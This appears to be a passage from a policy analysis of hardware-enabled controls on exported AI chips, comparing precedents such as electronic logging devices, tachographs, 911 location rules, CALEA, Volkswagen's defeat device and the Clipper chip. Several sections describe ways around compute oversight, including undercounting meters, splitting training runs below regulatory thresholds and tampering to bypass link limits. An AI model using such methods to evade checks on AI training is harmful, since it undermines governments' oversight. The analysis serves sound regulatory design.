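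| Clipper chip | One complete design | Some users | Only when police tried to decrypt a message | One |
| AI chip location | Undecided | Smugglers and some owners | Yes, in staged diversions | Mainly Nvidia and AMD |

### Two ways to record a truck driver's hours

The United States and the EU both limit how long truck drivers can work, because tired drivers cause crashes. A driver or trucking company that wants more hours has a reason to falsify the record, and the recording device sits in the cab, where they can tamper with it. A smuggler could likewise tamper with an AI chip in their own data centre.

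The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking in the United States, issued *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* in 2015. The rule requires most drivers who keep daily logs to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

The technical appendix, in the Code of Federal Regulations, mostly specifies what the device must do. For example, it must be able to measure the truck's position to within half a mile at least once every five miles, but the supplier chooses the receiver and the software. The appendix is much stricter about the output. Every device must produce the same data in the same format and be able to send it to inspectors either by web services and email or by USB and Bluetooth. The rule is therefore close to a performance rule for measurements combined with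 an interface standard for records.

The format also affects accuracy, because the device rounds latitude and longitude to hundredths of a degree. Rounding can shift the reported position by up to about half a mile, and the permitted measurement error brings the total to about one mile. When a driver uses the truck for personal trips, the device rounds to tenths of a degree, which reduces the precision to about ten miles to protect the driver's privacy. BIS could similarly protect chip owners by giving inspectors a less precise location than the one measured.

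Suppliers certify their own devices. They must state how they tested each model, but they can use any procedure, including the official test that FMCSA publishes. The agency runs that test itself only if it decides to evaluate a model.

On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 electronic logging devices (ELDs) from its list of registered models, and manufacturers withdrew another 12, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*. The agency had already revoked 60 that year, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026), so the 2026 total reached 181. It reinstated one of them within a week. The figures for 2025 conflict. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) counts 62 new entries on the revoked list, while Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* gives 25 removals. The larger figure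 may include models that suppliers withdrew. None of these numbers measures how many drivers cheat, because any number of trucks might use a revoked model.

Some suppliers seem to have been selling help with falsifying logs. FMCSA gave no reasons for individual removals, but the Transportation Department's examples included a support line that would erase driving time while the driver was still on the road. Other suppliers uploaded fake logs during roadside inspections, or altered logs so heavily that trucks appeared to travel at 130 miles an hour. CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* describes vendors who cold-called trucking companies and offered to help them break the limits on driving time.

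The rule already prohibited devices from letting anyone erase the original data, or shorten automatically recorded driving time except to correct certain mistakes about who was driving. The requirement was clear, but no independent party had to test a device before it went on the list.

The prescribed data format didn't stop the fraud either. Each logged event includes a check value between 0 and 255, calculated from its contents. A random error has about a 1 in 256 chance of leaving the value unchanged, so the check catches most accidental errors. But the formula is public, so a supplier that rewrites an event can calculate a matching value. Each file also includes an authentication value that the supplier creates with its private key. FMCSA can use this value to confirm that the file came from a registered supplier's device, but a dishonest supplier can also authenticate a false log. A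 chip rule that relied entirely on the vendor's signature would have the same weakness.

Removing a bad device is also slow. After FMCSA sends a notice, the supplier has 30 days to respond. If it does, it gets up to 60 days after the agency reviews its response to make any required changes. The device can stay on the list throughout. After the November revocations, trucking companies had about 60 more days to replace their devices and had to use paper logs or logging software in the meantime.

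FMCSA tightened its vetting of electronic logging devices in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) lists this among its actions against "bad actors" who used fraudulent devices. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs*, staff now verify a supplier's contact details, technical specifications and photographs, and compare each application with lists of active and revoked devices. That should make it harder for a supplier to register a revoked device under a new name. But none of these checks requires staff to switch a device on, so they wouldn't reveal a secret editing function.

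FMCSA's new vetting system for ELDs does not require third-party certification (Lockridge 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*), which Canada already has (Wiseman 2025, *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*). The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants similar certification, along with regular reviews of certified devices and automated searches for impossible distances (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*). Land Line reported that the overhaul FMCSA announced in December 2025 could include an end to self-certification. The agency was also expected to propose changes to the logging rules in November 2026, but their content was unclear.

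The EU's tachograph regulation, in its consolidated version (European Union, 2024), names the device's parts. The main unit includes a processor, a memory, a printer, a display and two card readers, for the driver and co-driver. A separate sensor supplies the speed signal. A national authority must approve each model before its manufacturer can sell it. To get this "type approval", the manufacturer needs certificates for function, security and compatibility with other companies' equipment. Approved workshops then install and seal each unit.

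Police still find tampered devices. In one week in February 2021, officers across Europe checked 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses and found 796 manipulated tachographs, or about 0.24% of vehicles, according to *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) by ROADPOL, the European network of traffic police. In October 2020, they had found 321 cases in 206,304 trucks, or about 0.16%. The earlier figure leaves out buses, so the two rates aren't quite comparable. Neither is a good estimate of how common tampering is, because officers tend to stop suspicious vehicles but also miss well-hidden devices.

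The European Commission (2011) had listed several weak points years earlier: seals that failed to reveal tampering, vulnerable encryption, drivers who misused cards, and fraudulent or negligent workshops. A laboratory test of a new unit would be unlikely to find any of these problems except the vulnerable encryption.

Changing the design took a long time. According to a European Parliament summary of a later Commission report, detected manipulation was rising, and a more tamper-proof "smart" tachograph would become compulsory in new vehicles on 15 June 2019, eight years after the 2011 assessment. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* reports that a second version, which automatically records border crossings, became compulsory for heavy vehicles working outside their home country on 19 August 2025, fourteen years after the assessment.

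The EU also specified a feature before it was ready. The second version of the smart tachograph was meant to check digital signatures on signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which makes a position harder to fake. That satellite service was late, so the EU had to allow a transitional model. According to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026), new vehicles have needed the final version since 24 December 2025.

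Type approval hasn't removed the need for inspections. In 2021 and 2022, officers checked 3,564,138 vehicles at the roadside, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024). An owner can also leave the tachograph out. In July 2026, the EU extended the requirement to vans above 2.5 tonnes on international trips, and Trans.INFO (2026) reports that German police soon found three vans without one.

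These figures can't show which form of mandate works better, because FMCSA counts models and European police count vehicles. Comparing who cheated is more informative. In the United States, suppliers took part, probably because a small company could register a device cheaply and find customers who wanted a weak one. In Europe, where a few companies make approved tachographs, the cheating mostly involved drivers, owners and workshops. Independent approval seems to have kept out the worst suppliers, but it did much less to stop cheating by people with physical access to the device.

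The AI chip industry looks more like the European case. Nvidia would risk far more by helping customers cheat than a small maker of electronic logging devices would, while resellers and data-centre owners would have access to the chips and sometimes a motive to tamper with them. But a European officer can stop a truck and examine its tachograph, whereas BIS usually needs foreign cooperation to enter a data centre abroad. A design that relied on inspectors to find tampering would therefore work less well for exported chips.

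### Finding a mobile phone in an emergency

American rules on locating emergency calls come closest to a numerical performance rule for chip location. Mobile carriers must tell emergency operators where a caller is, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets how accurate that location must be. In 1996 the FCC announced a single target, within 125 metres in 67% of cases, but replaced it in 1999, before it took effect. The first version to take effect set different accuracy targets for network-based methods, which use signals at the carrier's towers, and handset-based methods, which usually rely on a satellite receiver.

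| Rule | Required accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1999, network methods | 100 m for 67% of calls, 300 m for 95% |
| 1999, handset methods | 50 m for 67% of calls, 150 m for 95% |
| 2015, horizontal position | 50 m or a usable address, for 40% of calls after two years, 50% after three, 70% after five and 80% after six |
| 2020, vertical position | 3 m up or down, for 80% of indoor calls |

The FCC used two sets of figures because handset methods worked only for customers who bought new phones. It let carriers introduce those methods gradually but required better accuracy in return. This was still odd for a performance rule, because an ambulance crew needs the same accuracy whichever method the carrier uses. If BIS set separate error limits for pings and audits, vendors would similarly have a reason to choose the method with the easier limit.

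The test conditions mattered as much as the accuracy targets. The Code of Federal Regulations required carriers to meet the older standard in each county or emergency call centre's area, but counted "outdoor measurements only". Suppose 70% of calls came from indoors, and a network method located 67% of outdoor calls but only 30% of indoor calls to within 100 metres. The carrier would meet the 67% target while locating only about 41% of all calls that accurately.

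The next rule, from the FCC (2015), covered all wireless emergency calls and used the same figures for every method. A carrier could also comply by sending an address that responders could use. This raised a measurement problem, because nobody knows exactly where most real callers were standing. The FCC's solution was to combine tests at known places with records of which method located each real call. If *u* is the share of calls that a method located and *a* is its success rate in the tests, the carrier's score is the sum of *u* × *a* over all its methods. For example, a carrier that located 60% of calls by satellite, with 90% success, and 40% from towers, with 50% success, would score

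0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

BIS could use the same calculation for a vendor that checked some chips by pings and others by inspection, as long as the tests included people trying to cheat.

The FCC had test results before it set a vertical accuracy limit for locating wireless 911 callers. In 80% of test calls, NextNav was accurate to within 1.8 metres and its competitor Polaris to within 4.8 metres, according to RCR Wireless News' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?*. Both companies said they could meet a 3-metre limit. The carriers' trade association wanted more evaluation first, but the FCC (2020) adopted the 3-metre limit, with a deadline of April 2021 for the 25 largest markets.

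AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon all missed that deadline. In June 2021 each settled with the FCC, paying $100,000 and promising to start sending vertical locations within a week. The sum was trivial for all three, so the rule's numerical requirement had little force on its own. An FCC decision (2020) required nationwide carriers to cover the whole country by April 2025 and gave smaller carriers another year.

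Even a correct measurement could be hard to use, because the rules let carriers report height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, while firefighters want to know the floor. If a phone is at 120 metres on that scale, the dispatcher has to know that the street is at 108 to work out that the phone is 12 metres above it. According to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Adopts FNPRM Aimed at Improving 911 Location Accuracy* (2025), the FCC proposed in March 2025 to require height above the ground instead, and asked about supplying the floor level. A performance rule for chips could have the same problem if it required accurate coordinates but BIS needed to know which side of a border a chip was on.

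This case is a good model for writing and measuring a target, but it offers almost no evidence about security. People calling an ambulance want to be found, so they won't try to fake their location. Carriers sometimes delayed because of the cost, but they had no reason to report false locations.

### Wiretaps without a prescribed design

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because the FBI feared that digital phone networks would make wiretaps impossible. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a carrier must, among other things, be able to deliver an intercepted call to police at another location without alerting the target, and must protect the privacy of everyone else's calls.

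The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) doesn't specify how to meet its requirements, and it gives law enforcement agencies no authority to require or forbid a specific design of equipment or service. This limit is much firmer than the one in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which only says that the act doesn't direct the Secretary to require certain designs.

The U.S. Code's *47 USC 1006* gives a safe harbour to carriers and equipment manufacturers that follow a public standard from an industry association or standards body. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) helped write the main standard, J-STD-025. It specifies the wiretapping features and the interfaces that deliver calls to police, so that different manufacturers can build compatible equipment.

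The arrangement moved the dispute over methods from Congress to the standards process. The FBI thought J-STD-025 left out capabilities it needed, while privacy groups thought it went too far, and both sides took their complaints to the FCC in 1998. The FCC ordered the industry to add six of the nine capabilities the FBI wanted, a court struck down four of them in 2000, and the FCC restored those four in 2002. CALEA had given the industry four years to comply, and the FCC extended the main deadline by 20 months, from October 1998 to June 2000. The June 2026 chip amendment allows one year in total, which is probably too little for a similar process to produce a standard unless the work starts before the law passes.

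Phone carriers had less to hide than chip smugglers do, and police could order a test wiretap and check what arrived. Chip location is harder to test on a live system because a false location can look just like a true one. Wiretapping also involved many carriers but only a few major equipment makers, so a standard saved much duplicated work. A standard for chips would save less, because Nvidia and AMD are the main exporters.

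CALEA systems also became targets. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telecommunications companies and copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance requests. The law had required carriers to protect such information, but neither that duty nor the safe harbour guaranteed that they would protect it well. A database of every exported AI chip's location would also attract spies, so a chip rule needs a test of the verifier's security as well as the vendor's.

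### Volkswagen's emissions software

American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit but let the carmaker decide how to stay within the limit. For most of the cars involved in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the limit was 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the car's speed, the steering-wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, or about 2.8 grams per mile. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

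Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The researchers could detect the excess without Volkswagen's source code because they measured the exhaust directly. Regulators then questioned the company for more than a year before it admitted to using the software in September 2015.

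Volkswagen's diesel cars evaded emission limits because they could recognise the official test. A rule that named the equipment would probably have failed too, although the case is often presented as a failure of performance rules. The cars already contained pollution controls, and an inspector with a parts list would have found them. The EU kept its emission limits and began adding on-road tests in 2017. American law also helped by banning "defeat devices", which reduce emissions controls in normal driving. This negative design rule allowed prosecutors to charge the company with more than exceeding emission limits.

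The Volkswagen case is most comparable to chips when the vendor is the one deceiving the regulator. Most of Volkswagen's customers didn't know about the software, whereas a smuggler would know that a chip was in the wrong country. But a chip vendor could also write firmware that recognised BIS's tests. Staged diversions at secret sites would show BIS how chips behave when the firmware doesn't detect a test, as the road tests showed the university for cars. They would be harder to arrange than road tests, which need only a car and the right equipment, because a tester has to move a chip and disguise its location.

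### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip is the closest example of a government specifying a complete security design. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to give the public strong encryption that police could still unlock with legal authority. The National Security Agency designed the system, including a secret encryption algorithm called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The government didn't force private companies to use the chip, but it hoped its own purchases would make the design a standard.

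To let police decrypt a call, the chip sent extra information with it, called the law enforcement access field. The field had 128 bits: 32 for the chip's identity, 80 for the call's encrypted key, and 16 for a checksum. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the checksum was valid. It couldn't check the rest of the field because it didn't have the sending chip's secret key.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way to exploit this. A user could generate random fields and test each one on their own chip until the checksum happened to match. The receiving chip would then accept the message, but police would find nothing useful in the field. With 16 bits, one random field in 65,536 passes on average. Blaze tested a prototype card that took about 38.5 milliseconds per attempt, so a false field would take

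65,536 × 0.0385 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

That was too slow for starting a phone call but practical for a stored message. Another 16 bits in the checksum would have raised the average time to about five years, but the 128-bit field had no room for them, and changing the format would have meant replacing chips already in use.

Every Clipper chip had the flaw because they all used the same design. Secrecy also made outside review harder, although Blaze found the flaw without knowing the algorithm, Skipjack, because he attacked the checksum. Distrust probably hurt Clipper more than the flaw did. Privacy groups, software companies and foreign customers disliked a chip whose keys the US government held, and few people outside government bought it. The administration had effectively dropped the design by 1996, and the NSA published Skipjack in 1998.

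Clipper resembles a level 5 chip mandate in several ways. Some users wanted to defeat the feature and had the device in their hands, as a smuggler would. Police would discover a false field only when they tried to use it, much as BIS might discover a missing chip only when it went to look. Clipper is also a precedent for Nvidia's worry about foreign customers, although a feature that reports location is far less intrusive than one that unlocks private conversations. The main difference is that Clipper's buyers could choose other encryption, while a data centre that wants the fastest AI chips has few alternatives. A compulsory chip feature could therefore be widely used despite considerable distrust, and a flaw like the one Blaze found would then be in many more machines than it was with Clipper.

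## Rules that mix results and methods, feature by feature

Researchers caught Volkswagen because they could measure a car's exhaust, and the FCC could enforce location accuracy targets because testers could place phones at known spots. Some of the features proposed for AI chips are much harder for outsiders to measure than others, so a government that wanted several features would probably need more than one kind of rule. For each feature, it helps to ask whether regulators can state the required result in numbers, whether an outsider can test it, and who has to trust the answer.

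### Features that outsiders can measure

Location verification is fairly well suited to numerical targets and testing. BIS can set numerical limits on missed diversions and false alarms, and a team can test the check by trying to fool it with chips at known locations.

An expiring licence is even easier to test. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a signed message that allows one named chip a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the chip's owner can't alter, and it uses licence numbers to reject old licences. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme that Ansari cites, it drops to 1% of normal performance. A tester can let a licence lapse and time a standard job, which under that scheme should take a hundred times as long.

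The difficulty with licences is that chip owners must trust whoever issues them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through such licences, places the authority in the key that signs them. A data-centre owner in Malaysia wants to know that the key's holder will keep renewing the licences, and no performance target can guarantee this. A rule can help only by prescribing who controls the key. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests that a licence could require the agreement of several governments and companies. If any three of five parties had to sign, no single party could stop the chips, but three could by refusing.

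A limit on chip-to-chip links is also easy to measure, but it is further from the government's goal. Ansari reports a proposal to keep traffic between an authorised group of chips and any chip outside it below 1 gigabyte a second. A tester can connect two groups and measure the traffic between them. The limit is meant to stop people from joining small groups into a cluster that could train a leading AI model, but Ansari found no analysis of what speed would do that without obstructing other work.

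INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. For a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, sending all 20 gigabytes at the permitted speed would take 20 seconds, less than 1% of that interval. A model a hundred times larger would need 33 minutes, so the limit would start to slow training unless the developers compressed the updates. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might have to tamper with only a few devices, which could pass averaged updates between groups of untouched chips. A vendor could therefore comply fully with a limit that no longer achieved much, so an early review date is important.

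| Feature | Can a rule state the result in numbers? | Can an outsider test it? | Who must trust the answer? | Form that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, as missed diversions and false alarms | Yes, with staged diversions | BIS and exporters | Performance rule with a common evidence format |
| Usage metering | Yes, as an error in the count | Only with jobs of known size | Regulators and, under a treaty, rival states | Accuracy target plus a meter that outsiders can inspect |
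| Expiring licence | Yes, as speed after expiry | Yes, by letting a licence lapse | The chip's owner, who depends on the issuer | Performance rule for the chip, design rule for control of the key |
| Link limit | Yes, as gigabytes per second | Yes, but not its effect on training | The exporting government | Performance rule with an early review |
| Tamper evidence | Only for attacks that someone has tried | Partly, by damaging samples | Inspectors, and everyone who relies on the other features | Design minimum plus attack tests |

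### Why a false count can look true

Usage metering could support laws that depend on how much computation was used to train a model. For instance, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Accuracy is easy to define in a trial. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations, so if a tester runs one multiplication with *n* = 10,000, the meter should rise by about 2 × 10¹². If *C* is the true count and *R* the reported one, the rule might be

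|*R* − *C*| ≤ 0.05 × *C*

Once the chip is in a customer's data centre, however, the regulator sees only *R*. The speed of light constrains an owner who fakes a location, but the only limit on a faked count is the most work the chip could have done in the time. Any lower figure is physically possible, because real chips often sit idle.

Small errors can matter, too. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, train a model for 30 days at 40% of capacity. They perform

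10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

operations, just over the EU threshold. If the meters miss 5%, the reported total is 9.85 × 10²⁴, and the model appears to escape the extra duties. Yet these meters would have passed the trial.

A regulator could compare the count with the site's electricity use. That would probably expose meters that showed a tenth of the true figure, but it is unlikely to reveal a 5% undercount. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training by its power use, and power use alone can't distinguish training from workloads such as climate modelling.

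Accurate counts can also mislead a regulator if a developer splits up a training run. The AI model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari cites an analysis in which a developer disguises that work as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. Every chip would report correctly, but the regulator wouldn't know that the runs belonged together. A metering rule therefore also needs a record of which chips worked on the same model.

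The rule must also name what to count. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy and clock cycles. If the rule names only floating-point operations, the usual arithmetic for training, an owner may be able to keep some of the work out of the count by using integers instead. Clock cycles are harder to falsify, but they accumulate even when the chip is doing nothing useful. Counting several quantities makes cheating harder, because a false figure has to be consistent with the others.

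Secret test jobs in customers' data centres would catch a meter that was always wrong, but would miss firmware that undercounted only after the owner sent a private command. To find such firmware, an inspector has to see where the chip stores the count, what can change it and which key signs it. Ansari proposes adapting existing counters for use with cooperative companies and developing sealed, purpose-built processors for international verification.

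One design uses 10,000 small blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, together equal to 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle. But Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for defences against electrical attacks. If a rule required only "a meter", the vendor could leave those defences out.

### Why tamper evidence depends on the design

A performance rule for tamper evidence might require inspectors to notice at least 95% of attempts to open a chip, but it is hard to decide which attempts should count. Suppose testers try 59 attacks and find a visible mark every time. If smugglers chose at random from the same range of attacks, this would be good evidence for the 95% figure, because a worse design would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). But smugglers will look for an attack that the testers didn't try. The tests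 would also ruin 59 chips, worth about $2 million at the H100's launch price.

What an inspector can see depends on the coating, seals and wiring around the chip, and on a record of how they looked when the chip left the factory. A rule can require these directly. It can also refer to an existing scale, such as the four levels of protection in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for secure processors. CNAS wants NIST to identify where the standard falls short for AI hardware.

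The level of protection should depend on what the feature is for. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that marks that reveal tampering are enough for checking what chips have already done, because nobody could tamper with large numbers of them unnoticed. A guarantee about what a chip *will* do needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gains control, since some attackers won't care if they are discovered. Such enclosures can be expensive for honest owners. If 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures disabled their chips by accident each year, owners would lose 100 working chips a year, worth about $3.4 million.

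Marks of tampering are useful only if someone looks for them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that tamper evidence may be enough where occasional inspections are possible, but BIS can't rely on access to foreign data centres. BIS could instead ask owners to return randomly chosen chips for inspection.

A rule that requires specific protections and also requires testing sample chips by attacking them is probably the best available. Inspectors can check chips against the list of protections, and a successful attack shows where the list is inadequate.

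### Agreements between rival states

Trust is much harder to establish when the verifier is a rival government. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, set two conditions for chips that could enforce rules on AI. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

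Petrie and Aarne develop this idea as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A sealed "guarantee processor" checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules, and it accepts a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. Such an agreement would prescribe the hardware but allow the limits to change.

Tests of results can't settle whether such a chip is trustworthy, because it could pass every trial and still respond to a hidden command from the country that made it. If the command were a 128-bit secret number, it would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a tester who tried a billion a second for a year would cover about one in 10²² of them. Rival states have little legal power over each other's vendors, so each would want to examine the other's design.

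*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways to reach a design that both sides accept. The two sides could review an existing design, preferably an open-source one such as Caliptra. They might still be suspicious after the review, since people have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The governments could also create a new design together and justify every choice to each other.

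If the two blocs couldn't cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock unless the two outputs matched. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. They might each build an enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which would add $1,700 to a $34,000 chip.

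They expect different parts to need different approaches. Reviewers can often check a processor's logic after the fact, sometimes with mathematical proofs. The science of physical protection is less developed, so the enclosure most needs joint design.

An open design also doesn't show what the factory made. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) evaluated defences against attacks during design and manufacture and found that no single technique was sufficient. This matters most when the adversary is a state. In Ansari's 2026 analysis of threats by type of adversary, a company that wants to avoid reporting mostly attacks firmware or exploits faulty licence checks. A well-funded non-state group might also disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use to extract a key. A state can rewire a chip's circuits, but not on thousands of chips, so the more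 serious danger is a back door built into a whole production run.

For an export rule aimed at smugglers, BIS can therefore rely mainly on attack tests and the cost of defeating the feature. A treaty between states would also need open designs and some oversight of factories.

Such a treaty is a distant prospect. Ansari finds that the features most useful for it, including metering and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a vendor starts work on them. If a vendor started in January 2027, this would happen in late 2030 at the earliest. Add-on parts for existing chips would be quicker but easier to detach. According to Ansari, the proposal's developers acknowledge that governments might also regard automatic enforcement as a violation of their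 sovereignty.

An openness requirement lets vendors choose any design, as long as they disclose it. In practice it would probably narrow their choice, because governments that had spent years examining one design would be reluctant to examine five. Every chip would then share one standard design and its flaws.

### Mixed rules for exported chips

BIS has legal power over American vendors, so an export rule needs fewer of these mechanisms. The main types of mixed rule combine results and methods as follows.

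| Mixed rule | Who decides | Who tests | How it is updated | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance goal with a safe harbour | BIS sets the target and approves one method; vendors may choose another | A laboratory tests the approved method; vendors prove alternatives | BIS adds or withdraws methods and keeps the target | Approval outlasts the method's security |
| Performance goal with an interface standard | BIS sets the target; a standards body sets the format | Laboratories test results; software checks the format | BIS revises the target; the standards body issues new versions | False evidence arrives in the correct format, or the committee is slow |
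| Design minimum with freedom above it | BIS lists the required parts; vendors choose the rest | Laboratories inspect and attack samples | BIS amends the list for new chips | Vendors stop at the minimum, and old chips lack the parts |
| Easier export terms for certified chips | BIS judges each application; vendors decide whether to apply | Vendors supply the proof; BIS reviews it with other agencies | BIS revokes or grants certification | The reward is too small, or BIS can't judge the evidence |

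A safe harbour is difficult to withdraw. If someone breaks the approved method, vendors will ask what happens to chips they sold in good faith. An expiry date on each approval would at least give them notice. The list of accepted methods in the Chip Security Act has no such dates, although the bill requires periodic reviews.

With an interface standard, BIS could tighten the target without waiting for the committee that controls the format. That committee could build on existing attestation standards, but it would have to add the terms for timing.

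A design minimum is most attractive where several features need the same parts. Location checks, meters and licences all need a key that the owner can't read, firmware that only the vendor can sign, and a block on reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. BIS could require those parts and leave the rest of the design to vendors. CNAS argued in January 2024 that governments needn't use such features immediately but could respond quickly to new threats once chips contained them.

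Foreign buyers might distrust a chip for that reason. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that features seen as intrusive or unreliable could weaken confidence in American products.

A design minimum also does little for chips already sold. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that a firmware update could add expiring licences to existing chips within a year, provided they have certain security hardware. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that many deployed chips lack the firmware needed for licences or location checks, and that this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

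### Easier export terms for certified chips

BIS rewrote its chip criteria in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). According to CNAS, BIS at the same time asked for hardware features that would limit the training of large AI models and said that chips with these features could be exempt from some controls.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) proposed a detailed version. At the time, an exception allowed a company in a partly restricted country to receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga would have cut this limit to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The certificate would have let each customer receive 1,500 more chips a year, worth $37.5 million at Burga's price of $25,000 each.

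To qualify, a chip would have to meet at least one of two goals:

- The exporter and BIS can easily and continuously verify, for example monthly, that the chip has not gone to a barred destination.
- The chip becomes much less useful for prohibited purposes, for example because its licence expires or its links slow down.

It would also need protection that resists or reveals tampering and is costly to bypass. For example, the cost of bypassing it could rise with the number of chips, so that a large smuggler couldn't spread the cost across them.

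The draft contains no error rates. Burga argues that BIS can't write precise specifications for technology that doesn't yet exist, so vendors should have to prove their case to BIS's satisfaction. Identical chips would need only one approval. Exporters would have to report successful attacks immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate. Leaving out error rates protects BIS from setting a bad figure early, but vendors would have to invest without knowing what proof BIS would accept. BIS would also need help from the Defense Department and NIST to judge the evidence.

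Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Cloud providers built services to meet that standard and now advertise them. The parallel is only partial, because encryption was already a mature technology and secure AI chips are not.

The lower cap might also be easy to evade. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Nine of them could together receive more than 1,700 uncertified chips, worth $42.5 million, for perhaps $45,000 in setup costs. The extra orders would give investigators more chances to notice the evasion, but the setup costs alone wouldn't deter anyone.

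Burga sees little risk to security because the proposal only tightens existing limits. If smugglers defeated a certified feature, the previous limit of 1,700 would still apply. This argument would no longer hold if BIS used certificates to loosen controls. CNAS suggested in December 2024 that licence applications for some countries could face a presumption of approval if the chips had secure location verification and a presumption of denial if they didn't. BIS could apply the same idea to the countries in its November 2026 rule, but a weak certificate would then let through chips that BIS might otherwise have refused.

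The scheme is also voluntary, so a vendor that sells mainly to unrestricted countries would have little reason to apply, whereas a mandate would cover every exported chip. Burga accepts that a mandate would be reasonable for delay-based location verification, which can use functions already on the chips, but prefers incentives for features that still need years of research.

### A location rule in four clauses

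Since location suits a performance rule with a common format, BIS could combine the two and add a safe harbour. A short draft might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

1. *Result.* In every country and for every chip generation, the vendor's method must detect at least 95% of diversions within 30 days. It may raise at most one false alarm a year per thousand correctly placed chips.
2. *Evidence format.* Every check must produce a signed message in a published format. The message must give the chip's identity, the verifier's random number, the measurement, the method, and the server or inspector responsible. Any verifier that BIS approves may request a check.
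3. *Test.* A laboratory that BIS assigns must stage 100 diversions against the method, with an opponent who controls the site and its network. At most four may go undetected, and every attempt counts. A vendor that adopts BIS's free protocol need only show that its chips run it correctly and protect their keys.
4. *Review date.* The figures and all approvals expire after two years unless BIS renews them. BIS must act sooner if an independent team defeats a method for less than $5,000 per chip on 1,000 chips.

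The test is stricter than the result clause. A method that misses exactly 5% of diversions would fail more than half the time, and a vendor would need a method that misses only about 2% to have a 95% chance of passing. A method that misses 10% would pass only about 2% of the time.

Nvidia could easily afford the trial. If each staged diversion cost $10,000, the total would be $1 million, or $1 per chip for a vendor with a million chips abroad. The evidence clause would require a bigger change, because Nvidia would have to let its chips respond to other verifiers. The result clause would also prevent Nvidia from averaging poor results for its older Hopper chips with better ones for new models.

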